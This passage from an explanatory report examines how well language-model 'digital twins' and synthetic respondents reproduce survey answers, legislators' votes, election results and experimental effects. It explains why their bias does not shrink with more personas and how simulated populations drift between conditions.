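Part of the disagreement comes from how the correlations are calculated. Peng and colleagues point out that Park and colleagues reported correlations across questions for each person, whereas their own are across people for each question. A correlation across questions can be high even when a twin contains no information about its person. Suppose the public's average answers to three questions are 7, 5 and 2, and every twin gives exactly those answers. Someone who answers 6, 6 and 1 has a correlation of 0.92 with their twin, because both answer the third question with a much lower number than the others. Across people there is no correlation, since all the twins give the same answers.

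This cannot be the whole explanation. In their revised paper, Park and colleagues also estimate how closely twins and people agree on individual GSS questions, using a form of correlation that treats each answer as a rough reading of an underlying scale. For twins given both interviews and survey answers, the correlation was 0.64 on questions with ordered options, compared with 0.76 between people's own answers when they took the survey twice. This kind of correlation is usually higher than an ordinary one, but not by enough to explain the difference between 0.2 and 0.64.

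The questions also differed. The GSS has run since 1972, and a model's training text contains many reports on who gives which answers to it. The Columbia studies included questions that nobody had asked before. In one study, the twins showed a strong default effect (the tendency to stay with the preselected option) in a famous experiment but did not show one in a new experiment. Verasight found a similar contrast in simulated polls of the whole population, with errors of about two points on much-polled questions such as Donald Trump's approval, but as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent ones.

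The overlap between the profile and the test questions probably matters most. When Park and colleagues' twins answered a GSS question, the survey data in the prompt included the person's answers to all other GSS questions except the few asked at the same time. Someone's view of one government programme is a good clue to their view of another. The Columbia twins, by contrast, had to predict opinions about hiring algorithms from personality tests and reasoning puzzles.

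Conventional statistical models support this explanation, because they show how much predictive information the data contain independently of any language model. Both teams trained decision-tree models on other participants' answers to the question they wanted to predict. On Park and colleagues' data, the model reached 72.6% accuracy, almost the same as the best prompted twins. On the Columbia data, the correlation stayed below 0.29 even when the model was trained on 650 people. If a model trained on hundreds of people's answers to the question cannot do better, the 500 earlier answers contain little relevant information, and a better language model would not find much more. Peng and colleagues tried several language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and their best result was a correlation of 0.232 from GPT-4.1 with its temperature set to 0. A summary one tenth as long as the full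 data did about as well.

If the question is about a new tax, ten answers about taxes and welfare may help a political twin more than 500 about personality. Park and colleagues' results suggest that training would help too. An open model, Qwen3.5-27B, improved from 69.0% to 75.2% after training on other participants' interviews, survey answers and responses to the target questions. After training with demographic facts alone, it reached only 62.2%. But this training requires real answers to the target questions, and a pollster who already has those may not need a twin to predict them.

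### Finding the right memories

If relevance matters more than volume, software could use retrieval, which means searching a person's history for the answers closest to each new question and putting only those in the prompt. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, tested retrieval on the LISS panel, which surveys the same Dutch households year after year. They built twins of 500 people from their answers to one-off surveys before 2023, then had the twins predict the same people's 2023 answers to the panel's regular questionnaires on subjects such as health, work and politics. The table gives the results for GPT-5.4. In the last column, 0 means the simulated and real answers have the same distribution.

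| What the model received | Exact matches | Distance between distributions |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 47.8% | 0.530 |
| 34 background facts | 50.7% | 0.375 |
| Facts and a summary of earlier answers | 52.1% | 0.338 |
| The same, plus the earlier answers closest in meaning | 53.1% | 0.306 |

Each addition helped, but together they matched only about five more answers in a hundred than the question alone. The history improved the group's distribution of answers far more than it improved the individual predictions. Gemini 3 Flash did slightly better, at 53.6%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 slightly worse. The twins also failed to reproduce which people resemble each other. When Jia and colleagues clustered the respondents by their real answers and then by their twins' answers, the two sets of clusters had almost nothing in common.

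Accuracy depended mostly on how much people disagreed about a question. Twins did best on questions that most people answer alike and for people with common patterns of answers, which is the 90/10 problem again. Accuracy was about equal for men and women and across age groups, but the comparison did not cover education, income or ideology, where the Columbia team found differences. Politics and values were among the subjects where the twins' overall distribution of answers was most accurate. This is consistent with the low correlations on political questions in the Columbia study, because a simulation can have the right number of people on each side of an issue while getting individual people's positions wrong.

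Suchecki and Florès's simulation of 14,000 Europeans, described earlier, shows how a twin can resemble a type of person more closely than the particular person it is meant to copy. They used a regression to estimate the typical answer of real people with each profile of 31 facts. Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers correlated at 0.59 with this typical answer but only 0.28 with the actual person's answer. For GPT-5-mini, the correlations were 0.55 and 0.26. Real people's answers correlated at 0.44 with the typical answer for their profile.

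A regression trained on other respondents predicted people's answers from the 31 facts with a correlation of 0.44, well above Gemini's 0.28 from the same facts. The models relied on only a few of the facts. According to Suchecki and Florès, the fact closest in meaning to the question tended to dominate the answer. When the researchers removed GPT-5-mini's most influential fact, the second most influential one took its place on 13 of the 15 questions. A longer profile gives a model more facts that could dominate an answer, which can make its answers more predictable without making them more like the person's.

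### Twins of legislators

Politicians should be the easiest people to copy, because their speeches, posts and votes are public and many of them appear by name in models' training data. Helm, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress*, used a database of over 3 million X posts by more than 1,100 members of Congress. For each bill, they wrote 20 questions, retrieved each member's most relevant earlier posts and had a small Llama model answer as that member. They then mapped the members by how similar these answers were and used the map to predict votes, with an average accuracy of 87%. An earlier system they cite reached 92.1% in the House of Representatives with profiles that included past votes.

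These scores are far higher than those for ordinary citizens, but predicting votes from party labels alone would also score far higher. If 95% of members vote with their party on a bill, predicting the party line for everyone is 95% accurate but wrong about every member who breaks with the party. The twins also imitated individual style unevenly. In a test on 100 members, a classifier tried to tell each member's real posts from the twin's. It found this as hard as telling two sets of the member's real posts apart in only 16 cases.

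The European Parliament is a harder test, because members belong to both a national party and a European group, and the two sometimes disagree. Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025), in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, simulated 27,770 individual votes by 710 members on 47 proposals from 2024. They gave the models the debate arguments with names and parties removed. They scored the predictions by weighted F1, which combines how many votes of each kind a model finds with how often its predictions of that kind are right. Always predicting the majority vote scored 0.666, and the best model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 0.793.

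That model did best with a short list of facts: name, gender, age, birthplace, country, European group and national party. It scored 0.779 when given a summary of the member's Wikipedia article instead. Longer biographies helped only the smaller models, and not consistently. National party was the most useful fact, as political scientists would expect. The simulation was most accurate for the centre-left and progressive groups and least accurate for the far left and far right. The model also predicted too many votes in favour and almost no abstentions. About 6% of the real votes were abstentions, which are often deliberate.

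## Why more synthetic respondents do not reduce the error

Adding more simulated people usually doesn't make a simulated poll more accurate, because its errors seldom come from having too few respondents. In ordinary polling, a larger sample does give a more accurate result. Adding simulated people is quick and cheap, while giving the model more facts about each person takes interviews or long questionnaires and helps only when the facts bear on the question.

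### Sampling error and model error

If a pollster asks 500 randomly chosen people about a policy, another 500 would have given a slightly different result. Statisticians call this luck of the draw sampling error. A simulated poll has it too, since the software picks personas, and often their answers, at random. It also has model error, which is the difference between the public's real opinion and the result that the simulation would give with an unlimited number of personas. For a simulated poll with n respondents, the mean squared error is

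MSE = (m − μ)² + σ²/n

where μ is the true share in favour, m is the share that the simulation would give in the long run, and σ² is the variance of a single simulated answer. The first term is the bias squared. Only the second term shrinks as n grows.

A random sample of people has no bias, so its error depends on the number of respondents. The 95% margin of error for a result near 50% is 1.96 × √(0.25/n), which is 4.4 points for 500 people and 1.4 points for 5,000. Verasight also went from 500 to 5,000 synthetic respondents in THESEUS, the simulation described earlier in which GPT-5.4 gave a probability for each answer. The average error fell from 6.8 points to 6.7, but it would have fallen to about 2.2 if it had all been sampling error.

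Those two figures allow a rough estimate of both terms if Verasight's average absolute errors are treated as root-mean-square errors. Their squares are 46.2 and 44.9, and the difference is nine tenths of the sampling term at 500 personas. That term is therefore about 1.5 and the squared bias about 44.7, so even an infinite number of personas would leave an error of 6.7 points. Rounding in the published figures could lower this limit to 6.6. The usual margin of error leaves out the bias. With 5,000 personas it would be 1.4 points, about a fifth of the error Verasight measured.

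Polls of real people also have a bias term. Verasight estimates that 0.5% to 2% of Americans complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts, and these people may differ from everyone else in ways that weighting does not correct. Interviewing 100,000 people would not remove any such bias either. To estimate the error of a real poll, Verasight repeatedly drew samples of 1,000 people from its own 15,000 interviews and measured how far each sample's result was from the full result. THESEUS came close to this standard on two questions, Donald Trump's approval and the "generic ballot" (which party people would vote for in the congressional elections), but fell well short of it on many others. The standard slightly favors real polls, because samples drawn from the same interviews share whatever bias those interviews have.

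The error in THESEUS fell when Verasight changed how the simulation worked. Having GPT-5.4 reason through a persona's party, ideology, past votes and news habits before answering cut the average error from about 8.0 points to 6.7. Moving every persona's answer partway towards the model's direct estimate of the national result also helped, especially on recent events, although the personas then contribute less to the final estimate. Newer models, combinations of models and live news did not help.

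Some of the remaining error came from the personas, because the statistical models that supplied traits such as party and past vote missed the real distributions by about 3.6 points on average. Verasight attributes the other 3.0 points, approximately, to the language model, but the two errors may not simply add, since a persona with the wrong party can also get the wrong answer for that party. The statistical models needed the 15,000 real interviews, which Verasight says would cost $65,000 to $70,000.

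### How many people a model is worth

*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) presents a method for finding the point at which extra simulated answers stop adding information. In its example, the true figure for a yes/no question is 40%, but the model's long-run figure is 60%. With ten simulated answers, an ordinary 95% confidence interval around 60% runs from about 30% to 90%, which includes the true figure but is too wide to be of much use. With 1,000 answers, the interval runs from 57% to 63%, so it looks precise but excludes the true figure.

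The method needs a set of similar questions that real people have already answered. For each question, the researcher generates simulated answers and calculates an interval from the first answer, the first two, the first three and so on. All the intervals are wider than usual by a fixed factor, because intervals from a biased simulation can otherwise miss too often at any sample size. The researcher then counts how often the intervals miss the average of the real answers, and keeps the largest number of simulated answers for which the miss rate is acceptable at that number and at every smaller one. For a 95% interval, the acceptable rate is 2.5% rather than 5%, because the real averages are themselves estimates from samples, and the count may include only about half of the true misses.

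If the method gives 30, the researcher should generate 30 simulated answers to the new question and report the resulting wide interval. For yes/no questions, Huang and colleagues show that this number is also an effective sample size, the number of randomly sampled people whose answers would be equally informative. They compare the model to the Mechanical Turk, an 18th-century chess machine with a human player hidden inside. It is as if 30 real people sat inside the model and one of them answered each prompt, so a thousand prompts would still reach only those 30 people. The guarantee holds on average across questions like those in the calibration set, but not for every individual question or for questions unlike those in the set.

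Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, used a simpler definition. They divided the variance of one person's answer by a model's average squared error, which gives the number of randomly chosen respondents whose combined answers would be equally accurate. They tested 16 models on 961 questions from seven older survey programmes, mostly by asking the models what percentage of people would choose each option.

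| Source of the estimate | Worth in respondents |
|---|---|
| Equal shares for every option | 4 |
| Average real answer to other questions with the same options | 8 |
| Another population's real answer to the same question | 10 |
| Five small open models | 6 to 8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 21 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 23 |
| All 16 models combined | 25 |

On a question that splits people 60/40, 23 random respondents would typically miss by about 10 points. The models did better on 250 questions from recent polls, where they were as accurate as 7 to 49 respondents, and 49 respondents would typically miss by 7 points. These figures are averages, and the errors varied widely between questions. The best model's error was below its average on three quarters of the questions, but the worst tenth produced half of its squared error. That model was only as accurate as 13 to 17 respondents on surveys such as Afrobarometer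 and Latinobarómetro, which cover people who write less of the text on the internet.

Bang and colleagues also found that having a model answer as 16 different personas was not consistently more accurate than asking it once for the percentages.

Adding models from different companies helps little, because their errors are too similar for averaging to cancel much of them. If two equally accurate models have errors with correlation ρ, their average is worth 2/(1 + ρ) times as many respondents as one model alone. A second model therefore doubles the worth if the errors are uncorrelated, but adds only 11% at a correlation of 0.8. GPT and Claude models of similar strength had correlations of 0.68 to 0.81. Counted separately, the 16 models would be worth 207 respondents, but together they were worth 25, even with weights chosen after the fact to give the best result. When the best model missed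 by more than five points, the second-best model erred in the same direction 93% of the time, so a pollster can't treat agreement between them as confirmation.

*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which compared 37 models on psychological questionnaires, also concludes that averaging their answers gains little, though on weaker evidence. The models' answers were about as similar to one another (0.73 on the paper's similarity score) as a typical model's were to people's (0.71), but the best model's were closer to people's, at 0.81.

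### Does reproducing past polls predict new ones?

A simulation that reproduced past polls can be expected to predict new ones only if the model had not already learned the results, opinion has not moved since, and the new questions are like the old ones. Sellers of simulated respondents can point to impressive results on past surveys, which are meant to persuade customers that the simulations will also predict new ones. For example, StatSocial's *How Accurate Are AI Surveys?* reports that the company's digital twins came within 3.3 points, on average, of published results from Pew, Gallup and Nielsen, compared with 5 to 6 points for online panels that people sign up for themselves.

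Models learn from text that includes published survey results, and some seem to have memorised them. In Bang and colleagues' tests, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 respondents on 21 questions from the General Social Survey, whose results are widely cited, and between 13 and 79 on the other six survey programmes. Memorisation is hard to rule out by questioning a model. *Plausible but Not Valid* tested whether models could recite items from a published Lithuanian questionnaire, and concluded that memory of the wording did not explain their answers. The models could still have learned from the English version, and a model may have learned a survey's results without being able to recite its questions.

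An out-of-sample test avoids the problem of memorised results by using results that did not exist when the model made its prediction. Bang and colleagues' 250 recent questions qualify, because nine pollsters asked them between 1 October and 6 November 2026, after every model's training had ended. The models ranked in almost the same order as on the older surveys. This is some of the best evidence in favour of simulated polls, since memorisation cannot explain it. However, most of the recent polls came from the United States and Western Europe, where all the models are more accurate, so the result doesn't mean that models predict new polls better than old ones.

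Opinion can also change after a model's training ends. If approval of a president falls from 44% to 38%, a simulation may still give 44%, and increasing the number of personas from 500 to 100,000 will not correct it, though the nominal margin of error will shrink to 0.3 points. Most opinions move more slowly than that, so past polls are easier to match, but matching them is less impressive because repeating the previous poll would have worked too. For 44 questions that The Economist and YouGov asked Americans more than once within five weeks, typically 12 days apart, the earlier result was worth 286 respondents as a prediction of the later one. Models that did not have the earlier result were worth 18 to 86. Where a recent poll exists, a simulation should beat it before pollsters credit the simulation with predicting opinion.

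Unfamiliar questions cause the largest errors. These are some of THESEUS's best and worst results:

| Question | Average error in points |
|---|---|
| Generic ballot | 1.8 |
| Trump's approval | 2.1 |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 |
| Deportation policy | 9.2 |
| Likelihood of voting for a third-party candidate for Congress | 10.1 |
| The federal budget | 11.0 |
| Awareness of recent events in Venezuela | 12.8 |

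Verasight calculates that party, ideology and past vote explain more than 95% of the variation in people's answers to the first two questions, so a model that has those facts has little left to predict. Awareness of the US operation in Venezuela, by contrast, depends on whether people follow the news, and the operation took place after GPT-5.4's training. Novelty cannot be the whole explanation, because statehood for Washington, D.C. and the federal budget are old subjects. Opinions on them split less clearly by party, and pollsters ask about them less often.

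This also helps reconcile Verasight's results with those of Bang and colleagues, whose models did well on new polls. A new poll can contain familiar questions. The models were trained before anyone had published Trump's approval rating for late October 2026, but their training text contained thousands of earlier approval polls. Success on new polls with such questions is therefore weak evidence that a model can predict opinion on a proposal that nobody has polled before.

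Morris and Leff's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* (Verasight, 2026) used a broader set of questions, submitted by pollsters and market researchers. Morris and Leff surveyed 2,000 American adults and had GPT-5.2 answer as each of them. Over 52 questions with a single answer, the average error was 14.5 points. It was 12.1 points for politics and 23.4 for health care. The model came within 2.5 points on whether it is acceptable to restrict Black Lives Matter protests, but was 33 points off on whether employers respect online degrees as much as traditional ones. Morris and Leff left questions that allowed several answers out of the average because the model did so badly on them. On these questions, GPT-5.2 never chose 24 of the 77 options, including one that 40% of real respondents had chosen.

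These errors are about twice as large as those of THESEUS, but the two tests used different questions, and GPT-5.2 had to pick answers instead of giving probabilities. In both kinds of test, a larger sample would not remove the error. With 2,000 personas, sampling error on most options would be about one percentage point, but the simulation was off by more than 14.

In a September 2026 Pew Research Center study, Chapekis and colleagues also found that digital twins estimate overall public opinion poorly, in addition to the large errors for Republicans and Black adults mentioned earlier. Compared with human opinion, the simulated responses exaggerated the differences between demographic groups. Larger samples would reproduce these errors more precisely.

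Simulated respondents have had better results in a less ambitious use, pre-testing, in which researchers try out questions before paying for a survey. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) tested this with predictions registered before anyone had answered, and found that simulated respondents could rank questions that had not existed when the model was trained. Ranking is easier than estimating a percentage, because an error that affects every question equally leaves the order unchanged. The simulated respondents were still too well informed. Almost all were familiar with neighbourhoods that half of the real residents knew nothing about.

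### Forecasts of the 2026 midterm elections

People disagree about simulated polls partly because they disagree about what a poll is for. In *Frontiers in Making up People*, Recht (2026) distinguishes measuring public opinion, which is hard to define, from forecasting something countable, such as votes. Recht is baffled by the enthusiasm for simulated respondents but considers language models excellent at prediction. Verasight also describes simulated samples as predictions rather than measurements. If they are predictions, they should do well at forecasting elections.

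Verasight ran that test with the forecasts described earlier, which covered 14 Senate races five weeks before the vote. It drew 1,000 personas for each state from a table of 21 million combinations of traits, after adjusting the table to match the 2024 election results and Pew's 2026 figures for party identification. GPT-6 Sol then estimated how likely each persona was to vote for each candidate. The errors below are in the margin between the two parties, in percentage points. Root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared error, so large misses count for more. The third row is calculated from the first two.

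| | Simulated polls | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Root-mean-square error without that lean | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| Correct winners | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

More personas would have made little difference here as well. With 1,000 independent respondents per state, the sampling error in the margin would be about 3.2 points. Removing it would lower the simulated polls' error only from 8.3 points to 7.7. The real benefit would be smaller, since each persona contributed a probability, which varies less than a single vote.

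Fourteen races are too few to establish that polls are generally better. A single race that the simulation missed by 20 points and the polls got exactly right would account for the whole difference in root-mean-square error. The races are also not independent, because a national swing affects all of them. Verasight used preliminary returns as of 5 November, so the final counts may change the figures slightly. Verasight has an interest in selling human surveys, but this is less of a concern because it published a method that others can repeat and reported that the polls also missed by a large margin.

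*The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls* (Dimock, 2026) had given reasons to expect such a miss. People are bad at predicting whether they will vote, especially in midterms, when turnout is lower. Cheap polls of volunteers have multiplied, and fake respondents, some of them run by AI, distort the results, particularly for young and Hispanic adults. None of this explains why the polls leaned Republican, but it does mean polling averages were an easier benchmark to beat than usual, and the simulation still did not beat them.

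The 2024 data may partly explain the simulation's own lean. Verasight had adjusted its personas to an election that Trump won, and Democrats did better in 2026 than either the polls or the simulation had indicated. Verasight has not tested this explanation, but the pattern of errors fits it. Compared with the CNN Voter Poll, the simulation erred most for young voters, independents who lean to neither party, and people who did not vote in 2024. Party and past vote are poor predictors of what these groups will do next.

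It usually got the direction of differences between groups right (the correlation with the Voter Poll was 0.79) but made them too small. Pew found exaggerated differences instead. The answer format may partly explain this contrast, since asking for probabilities also made the parties too alike in THESEUS.

Another forecast of the same midterms erred in the opposite direction. Jonaitis and other political scientists simulated voters in the House elections. They gave their personas invented biographies, memories of important events and, for some, recent news, then took them step by step through deciding whether to vote and for whom. A statistical model turned the answers into national and district estimates. The simulation put Democrats ahead by 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average.

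Giving the personas more than demographic traits moved the estimate towards the Democrats, which was the right direction according to the polls, but moved it too far. Personas with access to news favoured the Democrats more than those without, although the difference was very uncertain. Jonaitis and colleagues say that a leftward bias persists and that their comparisons do not settle how accurate the method is. Their forecast came from a single week, and they compared it with polls rather than votes.

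The two teams simulated the same electorate in the same autumn. One forecast was 5.7 points too Republican, and the other was 10 points more Democratic than the polls. The teams forecast different chambers and used different benchmarks, but sampling error could hardly explain a difference this large. The difference came from choices such as which past data to match and what to tell the personas, and adding personas to either forecast would not have changed those choices.

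Verasight also generated answers to several questions from the 2026 Cooperative Election Study before that survey's results were published. Once the results are out, researchers can run the same kind of test on opinions as well as votes.

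## Why a twin's answer to "what if" is not a causal effect

Forecasting an election requires predicting what people will do as things stand, but a campaign choosing between two advertisements, or a government considering a new tax, needs to know how people's answers would change if it acted differently. A researcher can show a twin one message, erase the conversation and show the same twin another, which is impossible with a person. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) counts this among the biggest advantages of simulation, since researchers are "always able to observe the same subject under any treatment state". However, the twin may no longer represent the same person when it answers after the second message.

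### Potential outcomes and randomisation

Statisticians describe the problem in terms of two potential outcomes for each person. Y(1) is the answer the person would give after seeing a message, and Y(0) is the answer they would give without it. The effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0), and the average effect in a population is E[Y(1) − Y(0)]. Nobody can observe both outcomes for one person, because the person either saw the message or did not.

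Comparing people who saw a message with people who did not is a poor way to measure the message's effect. Suppose a campaign emails its supporters a message against a fuel tax, and 70% of those who read it oppose the tax, compared with 40% of everyone else. The 30-point difference is weak evidence that the message worked, because the campaign's supporters probably opposed the tax already. Party is a confounder here, a trait that affects both who receives the message and what they think of the tax.

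Random assignment removes the problem. If researchers toss a coin to decide who gets the email, the two groups will be alike on average in party, income and every other trait, including traits that nobody measured. Any difference in their answers is then due to the email or to chance, and differences due to chance tend to shrink as the sample grows.

"What do people who saw this message think?" and "What would these people think if they saw it?" are different questions, and only the second is about cause and effect. Most of the text that language models learn from bears on the first, because it records what people said in situations they had often chosen for themselves. *Experimental and Observational Inferences from LLMs* examines how researchers can use a model to answer the second question without mistakenly accepting an answer to the first.

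### How a message changes the simulated person

Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, argue that a simulated experiment resembles an observational study even when the researcher designs it as a randomised trial. It works in four steps:

1. The researcher gives the model a profile, L, such as "a 45-year-old woman".
2. The researcher adds a condition, A, which is 1 if the prompt includes the message and 0 if it does not.
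3. The profile leaves out most of the person, such as her party, her religion and how closely she follows the news. Lin and colleagues call these missing traits X. The model in effect fills them in from everything in the prompt, including the message.
4. The model answers as the person it has filled in. The answer is Y.

The third step causes the problem. A real woman's party was settled before she opened the email. But in a model's training text, people who read the same message tend to have things in common, so the message is a clue to who is reading it.

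In a randomised trial, the average answer of people with profile L under condition a is

E[Y(a) | L] = Σ E[Y | A = a, X, L] × P(X | L),

where the sum runs over all combinations of missing traits. In a simulation, it is

E[Y | A = a, L] = Σ E[Y | A = a, X, L] × P(X | A = a, L).

The first factor, how a fully described person responds, is the same in a trial and a simulation. The second factor, the mix of people, is fixed in a trial but can depend on the message in a simulation.

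Suppose a message raises support for a policy by 2 points in both parties, from 70% to 72% among Democrats and from 30% to 32% among Republicans. The model simulates equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans without the message, but 60% Democrats and 40% Republicans with it.

| | Without the message | With the message | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support among Democrats | 70% | 72% | +2 |
| Support among Republicans | 30% | 32% | +2 |
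| Overall, if the mix stays 50/50 | 50% | 52% | +2 |
| Overall, in the simulation | 50% | 56% | +6 |

The 56% is 0.6 × 72 + 0.4 × 32. Four of the six points are spurious, because they come from replacing a tenth of the simulated people with people who are 40 points more likely to support the policy. If the mix had moved the other way, to 40% Democrats, simulated support would have fallen to 48%, even though the message raised support in both parties. Generating more personas would not fix this, because the mix would still change.

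Lin and colleagues call this change "user drift". Stating the party in the profile would prevent it in this example, but a model can still simulate a more committed Democrat in one condition than in the other.

Gui and Toubia raised the problem in 2023, in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, after finding signs of confounding in simulated economics experiments. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) summarises their argument that changing the treatment in a prompt may also change traits and circumstances that should stay fixed. For example, if a prompt gives a higher price for a drink, the model's answer might reflect a richer shopper or a more upmarket shop, and would then mix the effect of the price with the effects of those other changes.

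Telling the model that it is taking part in a randomised experiment does not easily solve the problem. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) argue in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* that a model may misread what the treatment is if it does not know the design, but that if it does know, it may react to the set-up, which real participants usually cannot see.

### Testing for drift

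A message can't change a participant's race, so if the race of the simulated people depends on which message they read, the model is simulating different people for each message. Lin and colleagues use traits like this, known as negative controls, to detect drift. They measure it by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each answer's shares in the two conditions. In the example above it is ½ × (|0.6 − 0.5| + |0.4 − 0.5|) = 0.1. A distance of 0 means the two simulated populations match on that trait, and 1 means they have no answers in common.

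The tests covered six models: Gemini 3 Flash, Gemma 4 31B, two versions of Qwen3-30B, GPT-OSS-20B and the much smaller Gemma 3 4B. Most runs used 100 personas with 30 trials each, but Gemini had only 10 personas and 5 trials because it was too expensive to run at that scale. The personas began with only an age and a sex.

In the survey experiment, the researchers gave the model either a statement that presented border security as a top concern or one that argued that immigrants contribute to the economy and that enforcement matters less than reform. The model then rated reducing illegal immigration as a high or low priority for the federal government. In separate copies of the same conversation, the researchers asked about citizenship, race, party, ideology and five other policy priorities. In two further experiments, an AI assistant praised or criticized a book or a film, and the simulated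 user then said how likely they were to read or watch it.

Before any correction, the two simulated populations differed substantially across models and experiments. The main exceptions were GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 3 4B, which drifted very little in the film experiment. Lin and colleagues suggest that stronger models drift more because they are better at inferring a coherent person from scattered clues. This explanation fits the film results but not the survey, where the small Gemma 3 4B drifted most.

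The test shows some drift where there is none, for two reasons. First, answers vary by chance. If a persona's answers about a trait split evenly between two options, the average distance is about 0.10 with 30 trials per condition and about 0.25 with Gemini's 5 trials, even without drift. Second, some of the "fixed" traits could really change. A person who has just read about national security might sincerely give terrorism a higher priority. Race and citizenship are safer controls, though a model can keep those constant while drifting in other ways.

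### Fixing more traits

The remedy is to add the missing traits to the profile so that the message can no longer change them. After each trial, Lin and colleagues ask the simulated person about a trait such as religion. They pool the answers from both conditions, draw one at random and add it to the profile used in both. Then they repeat the trials with the longer profile and measure the drift again. They add traits two at a time, starting with six general ones (region, income, education, marital status, religion and religious attendance) and then using 20 questions written for the experiment, such as whether the person works in an industry that employs many immigrants.

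In the survey experiment, fixing more details about the person had reduced drift for most models by the end. But for several models, including Gemma 3 and Qwen3, drift rose as the researchers fixed region, income, education and marital status, and began to fall only when they added religion and the targeted questions. Silicon samples usually rely on general demographic traits like the first four. Fixing details worked less reliably in the book and film experiments, where it had little effect on GPT-OSS-20B.

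The estimated effects also changed during the first few rounds and then settled, as they should if drift had been distorting them. This evidence is indirect, because Lin and colleagues did not run the experiments on people, so they cannot tell whether the final estimates are closer to the truth. The remedy could also remove part of a real effect. One of the targeted questions is whether the US borders are currently secure. A statement about border security might persuade by changing that belief, and holding the belief constant in both conditions would then hide some of the statement's effect.

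Companies already run simulated experiments on the assumption that a detailed profile solves the problem. In *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship*, Zhu, Hou and colleagues (2026) describe twelve such studies for industry partners and argue that simulation lets a team vary one attribute while holding the rest of the person fixed, which is hard to do with real customers. But the software fixes only the attributes listed in the profile. In one study, simulated clients judged two revisions of a business contract. With detailed personas, the broader revision won by about 17 points, and without personas the narrower one won by about 16. The two prompts also differed in other ways, so the personas may not explain the whole reversal, but a shift in the kind of person the model imagines could plausibly change which option looks better. Zhu and colleagues present their results as hypotheses to test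 on people, not as predictions.

### Models often predict experimental results well

Simulated experiments can still be useful, because drift is not always severe. For *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 effects and 105,165 participants. They had GPT-4, now long outdated, simulate how Americans would respond in each condition, and subtracted one simulated average from the other to predict each effect. The predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones, and were at least as accurate as human forecasters' predictions. According to *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, the correlation was similarly high for unpublished studies, which GPT-4 could not have read about.

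A high correlation means that the model largely predicted which treatments work better than others, but the predicted effects can still be the wrong size. If three advertisements win over 1, 2 and 3 voters in a hundred and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect, but a campaign that budgets on the predictions will pay twice as much per vote as it expects. *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (2026) notes that the later version of the study found that the model systematically overestimated effects, and that its results were weaker for megastudies, which test many treatments against each other at once.

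GPT-4 was also poor at predicting the results of field experiments, which take place in ordinary life, and whether an effect differs by gender or ethnicity. The second weakness matters to campaigns deciding whom to target. Madden cites other work in which models predicted economic field experiments well but did poorly when the subject was gender or ethnicity.

The strongest recent evidence comes from *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026). Vivalt gave models the published plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomised, and asked them to forecast the size of each effect. The studies' results came out only after the models' training had ended. GPT-6 Astra made 862 forecasts for 21 papers released since May 2026. The errors below are in standard deviations of the outcome.

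| Forecast | Median error | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.053 | 0.098 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.082 | 0.122 |

The model's 80% ranges contained the real result about 80% of the time, and they were wider for effects that turned out harder to predict. On a yes/no question that splits people evenly, one standard deviation is 50 percentage points, so the median error is about 2.7 points. An error of that size is acceptable for a job-training scheme that moves outcomes by 15 points, but not for a political message that moves opinion by 2. Part of the error comes from imprecision in the experiments' own estimates.

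Vivalt had the model read a study plan and estimate a number, as an experienced economist might. The model did not simulate anybody, so there was no imagined participant who could drift. The forecasts also drew on information that a politician with a new idea would lack. A study plan describes the treatment and the outcome in detail, often with the researchers' own hypotheses, and Vivalt found that longer plans went with more accurate forecasts.

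These results show that models can predict much of what changes people's minds and behaviour, and a forecast from a model that has been accurate for similar treatments is useful evidence about cause and effect. A government could reasonably use a model to choose which of ten leaflets to test first. But a model can be accurate on average even when drift has distorted the comparison that matters to the user, and its record covers only the kinds of treatment that researchers have tried. *Validating language models as study participants* argues that success on known experiments does not justify trusting a model on new ones, because a resemblance between cases gives none of the guarantees that researchers normally require of a causal estimate.

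### When errors cancel and when they don't

An accurate effect does not require accurate answers. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) explains a condition that Perkowski worked out in 2025. It splits a twin's answer into the person's real answer plus three errors: one that belongs to the person and is the same in both conditions, one that belongs to the condition, and random noise. Subtracting one condition from the other removes the first error, and averaging over many people removes the noise. The estimate of the average effect is then right if the remaining error, written β, is equal in the two conditions:

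β₁ = β₀

The worked example violates this condition, since β₁ − β₀ is 4 points, even though the simulation without the message was exactly right.

This is why more lifelike twins may not predict effects better. *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* describes a test by Li and Ji (2026) with three families of models, eleven treatments and 59,508 participants. Accuracy in predicting people's answers could diverge from accuracy in predicting effects, and prompt changes that made answers more realistic did not reliably improve the predicted effects.

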